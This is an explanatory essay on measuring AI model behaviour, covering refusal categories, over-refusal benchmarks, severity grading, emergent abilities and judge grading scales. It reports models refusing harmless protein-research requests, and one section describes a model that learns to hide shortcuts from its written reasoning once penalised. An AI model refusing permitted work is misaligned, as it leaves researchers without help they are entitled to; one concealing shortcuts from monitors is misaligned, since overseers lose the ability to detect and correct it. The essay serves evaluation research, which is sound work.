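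The conclusion shouldn't depend on exactly where one category ends and the next begins. In *VISTA* (2026), a test of six models that interpret images, two models often refused to answer questions about people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person was Asian and 35.4% when the person was Black. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the rates ranged from 49.1% for Middle Eastern people to 64.7% for Asian people. Some refusals were explicit, while others were blank answers or general remarks about not judging by appearance. The gaps between groups persisted for all three types, so the finding doesn't depend on which types count as refusals.

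An evaluator should also check that the categories cover every relevant response. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three open-weight models on 100,000 real user prompts from the WildChat collection, using four categories: refusing, changing the subject, asking for clarification and answering. Beam refused 2.3% of the prompts, Kimi K3 2.4% and Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7%. However, Beam's four rates add up to only 99.2%. Rounding can explain at most 0.2 points of the shortfall, so at least 600 responses seem to have no category. If they were all refusals, Beam would have the highest refusal rate of the three instead of the lowest.

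Evaluators sometimes leave answers out on purpose. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, excludes refusals that came from a provider's service rather than the model. This removed 19 answers each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, about a tenth of the total, but only one for GPT-5. The exclusion makes sense in a study of how models word their refusals, but a user whose request is blocked gets no help whether the service or the model refused.

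The expected change also has to be large relative to both the sampling error and the judge's error. With 100,000 prompts, the difference of 0.4 percentage points between Beam and Nemotron is almost six standard errors. But if the models refused equally often, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of Nemotron's compliant answers and 0.1% of Beam's as refusals would produce the same difference.

### Did an update raise over-refusal?

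Two categories are enough for this question. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests come in groups of three that differ only in the protein involved: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under especially strict controls. The paper calls the third kind of request dual-use because the same help could serve research or a weapon. Each model answered every request five times, and for most models a panel of three other models voted on the labels.

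Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the requests about harmless proteins, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. A scientist whose automated pipeline stops at every refusal needs to know little beyond these rates. The refusals were also very similar, since the judges attributed 99.8% of those by Anthropic's models to safety policy.

The change is also far larger than the error. On 21 of the 47 harmless prompts, the model went from usually not refusing to usually refusing, and it never went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of such a one-sided result would be about one in a million. Across the study, the three judges each chose a different label for 2.0% of the answers. The tie-breaking rule then chose the most restrictive label, so a few refusals may be spurious, but this is very unlikely to explain a rise of 43.7 points.

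Weidener and colleagues call the update a regression because Opus 4.7 was no better at refusing dual-use requests. But Opus 4.5 already refused all of them, so this test couldn't have shown an improvement. The results also describe Anthropic's service as a whole, including any filters around the model, so they don't show whether the model itself became more cautious.

### Why the refusal rate ranks models badly

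Across all 141 prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Someone who took a high refusal rate as a sign of safety would rank Kimi as the safest model. The next table gives the rates separately for harmless and dual-use prompts, and for a further 15 requests that aim at harm and have no research purpose.

| Model | All 141 prompts | Harmless | Dual-use | Dual-use minus harmless | Clearly harmful |
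|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model separates dual-use requests from harmless ones with Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. (This equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, with the model as the judge.) Grok 4.20 has the highest J of all 19 models, at 0.787, although it ranks only seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi refuses nearly everything, including the harmless requests, so its J is 0.038.

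J counts refusing the dual-use requests as correct, which is debatable because those requests still have a legitimate research context. If we use the 15 clearly harmful requests instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth place to second, with a J of 0.922, because it helps with most dual-use research but refuses clearly harmful requests. Someone who wants scientists to get this help would rank it far above Opus 4.7, while someone who worries most about dual-use research would rank it far below.

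So the failure comes from pooling prompts that call for different behaviour, not from using two categories, since J is itself calculated from two refusal rates. The mix of topics has a similar effect. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, models declined 47% of requests for specialised advice and about 95% of requests about violent crimes, so a test with more questions about violence would give every model a higher refusal rate.

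Refusal rates also depend on how refusal is defined. The methods section of *RefusalBench* defines refusals as explicit refusals plus unresponsive answers, but the rates in its results match the total of explicit and indirect refusals. Switching from the first definition to the second raises the rate on dual-use prompts from 31.0% to 42.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 9.0% to 17.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The contrast between Grok and Kimi is the same under either definition.

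### Did compliant answers become more dangerous?

A refusal rate doesn't distinguish full answers from partial ones, because both count as non-refusals. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused less than 1% of the dual-use requests. But Llama helped fully with 98.3% of them, while DeepSeek R1 helped fully with 59.1% and gave partial answers to 36.2%, leaving out important elements. Half of the 18 leading models in the study often gave such partial answers and refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests.

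Weidener and colleagues report that counting partial answers as refusals hardly changes the ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.997. But on the dual-use prompts alone, their figures give a correlation of only about 0.9, and DeepSeek R1 moves from last place to eleventh. A partial answer may also be dangerous, depending on which elements the model left out.

OpenAI has moved from judging whether a model refuses to judging the harm in its answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to o3, a model that OpenAI had trained either to comply or to refuse. Both requests asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model refused the one that sounded suspicious and fully answered the one that sounded professional.

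For GPT-5, they based the reward in training on the answer:

r = h × s

Here s measures safety, from 0 (a severe violation of OpenAI's policy) to 1 (no violation), and h measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. A severely unsafe answer gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. An answer that declines but suggests a good alternative can still get a high reward.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points higher on malicious ones. A comparison of refusal rates might have made GPT-5 look less safe, because OpenAI trained it to give safe, general information in some cases where older models would have refused.

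Labelling answers "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show how dangerous the unsafe ones are, so the researchers also graded severity on four levels. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were in the two most harmful levels, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. In a controlled comparison that changed only the safety training, the new method led to slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests, but the researchers think the additional failures were probably milder. The rate of unsafe answers can therefore rise while their average severity falls.

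The severity figures describe only the unsafe answers. To get the share of all answers that are seriously harmful, we have to multiply each figure by the share of that model's answers that are unsafe. If 10% of o3's answers were unsafe, 4.3% of all its answers would be seriously harmful. If 20% of GPT-5's answers were unsafe, only 2.9% of all its answers would be seriously harmful.

Looking only at compliant answers can also mislead when the refusal rate changes. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of those answers are dangerous. An update makes it refuse 10 requests that it used to answer harmlessly. The share of compliant answers that are dangerous doubles from 25% to 50%, although the model gives the same five dangerous answers. An evaluator should therefore also report dangerous answers as a share of all requests, which stays at 5%.

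Detecting a change among compliant answers takes many prompts if the model usually refuses. Suppose 20% of one version's compliant answers are dangerous and 30% of another's are. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator needs about 290 compliant answers from each version. If the model refuses 90% of the prompts, the evaluator must collect about 2,900 answers from each version, including refusals, and if it refuses 99%, about 29,000.

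The right categories depend on what a study is trying to find out. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Because judges may disagree about whether a cautious answer is a refusal, it combines refusals and safe compliance for most of its measures. This makes the measure of unsafe compliance more reliable, but hides whether a model is safe because it refuses or because it answers safely. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle both text and images, reports both how often a model avoids harm and how often it refuses. GPT-5 avoided harm more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mostly because it refused.

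Severity scores can hide refusals too. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives refusals the lowest grade on its harm scale. Claude models had the highest refusal rates, which contributed to their low harm scores. If such a model began to refuse less, its average harm score could rise even if its answers to the kinds of requests it already answered stayed the same. Reporting the refusal rate alongside the severity of the remaining answers avoids this confusion.

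### When training changes what a label means

A label can stop being a good measure once it affects training. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, but detects them only from its written reasoning. Before the penalty, the model takes a shortcut and mentions it in 20% of tasks, and takes one without mentioning it in another 10%. Afterwards, the shares are 5% and 25%, so the developer detects fewer shortcuts even though the model still takes them in 30% of tasks.

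Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would see a large improvement. Before the penalty, this count was a reasonable guide to how often the model took shortcuts. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts, which may be easier than not taking them. The evaluator needs a separate label for whether the model took a shortcut, based on what it did. Assigning that label is harder than looking for an admission in the reasoning, but a larger sample or a finer scale for how openly the model discusses shortcuts wouldn't solve the problem.

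### Gradual changes that look sudden

All-or-nothing labels can also make steady progress look like a jump. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which smaller language models almost entirely lacked and larger ones had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all L of its tokens are correct. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability pᴸ.

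The same arithmetic applies to safety. Suppose an agent's task has 20 steps, and an evaluator labels the task safe only if every step is safe.

| Chance that one step is safe | Chance that all 20 steps are safe |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If the share of safe steps rose from 80% to 90%, the share of safe tasks would hardly change, but a rise from 95% to 99% would look like a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. They also made image models appear to improve suddenly by choosing a strict enough measure.

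Wei replied that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful. A sum that is off by one is still wrong, and any partial credit would be arbitrary. Du and colleagues raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They found that on some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures. The choice of measure therefore seems to explain some of the jumps, but not all.

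Wei's reply and Schaeffer's argument are compatible because they concern different uses of a score. A customer who needs the whole task to be safe should look at the share of safe tasks. A developer who wants to predict how safe the next version will be should also track the safety of individual steps, since a small change in step safety can cause a large change in the share of safe tasks.

### Is the model slightly less polite?

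Two categories are a poor choice for this question. The line between "polite" and "impolite" doesn't mark an important change, answers on the same side of it can differ a lot, and moving it can change the result. A graded score also needs fewer answers to detect a small shift. But if the developer only wants to prevent insults, a count of insulting answers is better than an average score.

A third grade already helps considerably. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studies changes that a single threshold can't reveal. If t is the threshold and S is a score, the change is

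S′ = t + d × (S − t)

where d is a positive number. If d is 1.5, every score moves half as far again from the threshold, but none crosses it, so every label stays the same.

Suppose politeness scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores above 4 count as polite. After a stretch of 1.5 around 4, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The share of polite answers is 84.1% before and after. But the share below 3 rises from 2.3% to 4.8%, so an evaluator with a third category, "rude", for answers below 3 would see it double. (An evaluator with only the mean would think that the model had become more polite.)

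If the scores follow a bell curve, two fixed thresholds are enough to work out both its mean and its standard deviation. Let z₁ and z₂ be the distances of the thresholds t₁ and t₂ from the mean, in standard deviations, which we can find from the shares of answers below each threshold. Then

σ = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₂ − z₁)

and the mean is t₂ − z₂ × σ. In the example, z₁ and z₂ are −2 and −1 before the stretch, so σ is 1. Afterwards they are −1.67 and −1, and σ is 1.5. With only one threshold, there is one equation for two unknowns, and infinitely many bell curves fit the same rate.

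Cole tested this on answers to maths and science problems that a language model had judged on seven criteria. Stretching one criterion at a time for each subject gave 14 cases. The stretch was visible with three grades in every case, but with two grades in none. With 1,024 answers, a stretch of 1.5 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had an estimated power of at least 96.5% in every case.

This power is a best case, because the test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Cole also constructed the stretches instead of finding them in a trained model. The model of how scores normally change fitted the maths and science answers only approximately and failed on HealthBench, a medical test. Even three grades can't reveal changes within a grade, or a change that raises all the scores in the same pattern as a real improvement, as flattery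 might. In one constructed example, two models gave identical grades on all seven criteria, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 points. Distinguishing them would have required outside evidence, such as an answer key, rather than finer grades.

### Finer scales and noisier judges

Detecting a stretch takes at least three grades, and a few more keep most of the remaining information. But a judge may not use a finer scale consistently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the students' average and the models' average with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and lower for any disagreement. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100, and 0.805 on 0–10.

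This doesn't show that six grades are best. Raters could give fractions such as 3.7 on every scale, so the study compared the scales' ranges rather than how many grades they had, and it included no scale with two or three grades. With 150 items, the difference between 0.853 and 0.840 could also easily be due to chance. The best scale varied by task. Agreement was best on the 0 to 100 scale for judging whether two sentences had the same meaning, and on the 0 to 10 scale for judging the quality of a chatbot's answers. For toxicity, perhaps the task closest to politeness, agreement was 0.862 on the 0 to 5 scale and about 0.83 on the other two.

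*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) varied the number of grades. A judge scored two answers separately, and the researchers checked whether the answer people preferred got the higher score. They used either the judge's most likely score or the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. In one example, the most likely score for both answers is 5, but the averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so only the averages show which answer the judge rates higher.

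| GPT-4o as judge | 9 grades | 99 grades |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Average, rounded to a whole grade | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| Average | 88.0% | 86.7% |

The table gives the share of correct choices on the RewardBench collection, with a tie counting as half. Going from 9 to 99 grades helped only the rounded average, giving it fewer ties. Averaging helped more than increasing the number of grades, and it beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across the study. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may use fine scales better. Some services don't reveal the probability of each score, but an evaluator can approximate the average by asking the judge several times.

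We can estimate how noisy a graded score can be before a simple label becomes the better choice. Suppose true politeness has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores add random errors with a standard deviation of e. The scores keep 1/(1 + e²) of the information about a shift in the mean. An error-free label that splits the answers in half keeps 0.64, so the scores are better as long as e is below about 0.76. If the label puts only 10% of answers in one category, it keeps 0.34, and the scores are better until e reaches about 1.4. Labels have errors too, which raises these limits on e.

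An e of 0.76 means that 64% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between answers. In Li and colleagues' study, the figure for the panel of six models was 96% for toxicity but only 57% for the quality of summaries, on the scale from 0 to 5. Some of the disagreement about summaries may come from some judges being consistently stricter than others, a difference that would cancel out if one judge scored both versions of a model. Still, an evaluator should measure a judge's consistency on the behaviour in question before trusting small differences in its scores.

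### Storing scores and reporting categories

An evaluator can use both scores and categories by storing every answer with its graded score, using the scores to detect small changes, and publishing the category rates that people need for decisions. Storing 100,000 answers of 2,000 characters takes only about 200 megabytes. The evaluator should choose the thresholds before seeing the results and also publish the rates at neighbouring thresholds, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

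In a human evaluation of GPT-5 and o3, reviewers rated answers to 2,000 prompts as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. Yuan and colleagues reported that 90% of GPT-5's answers were in the two safer grades, compared with 85% of o3's, so GPT-5's share in the other two was a third lower. They also published the full distribution, in which GPT-5's share in the worst grade was half of o3's.

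Storing the answers themselves lets developers study questions the scores don't cover. For example, they can compare last year's answers with new ones to see whether the model's medical advice has changed, which a politeness score wouldn't show. If a developer replaces the judge, the new judge can also label the old answers, which shows how much of a change in the rate comes from the judge and how much from the model.

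Some answers are too dangerous to publish. For their 15 clearly harmful requests, Weidener and colleagues released the labels and a digital fingerprint of each prompt but kept the prompts and answers private. Other researchers can recalculate the rates from the labels, and those who obtain the prompts through approved channels can use the fingerprints to check that they are unaltered. But researchers can't check whether the labels are correct without seeing the answers.
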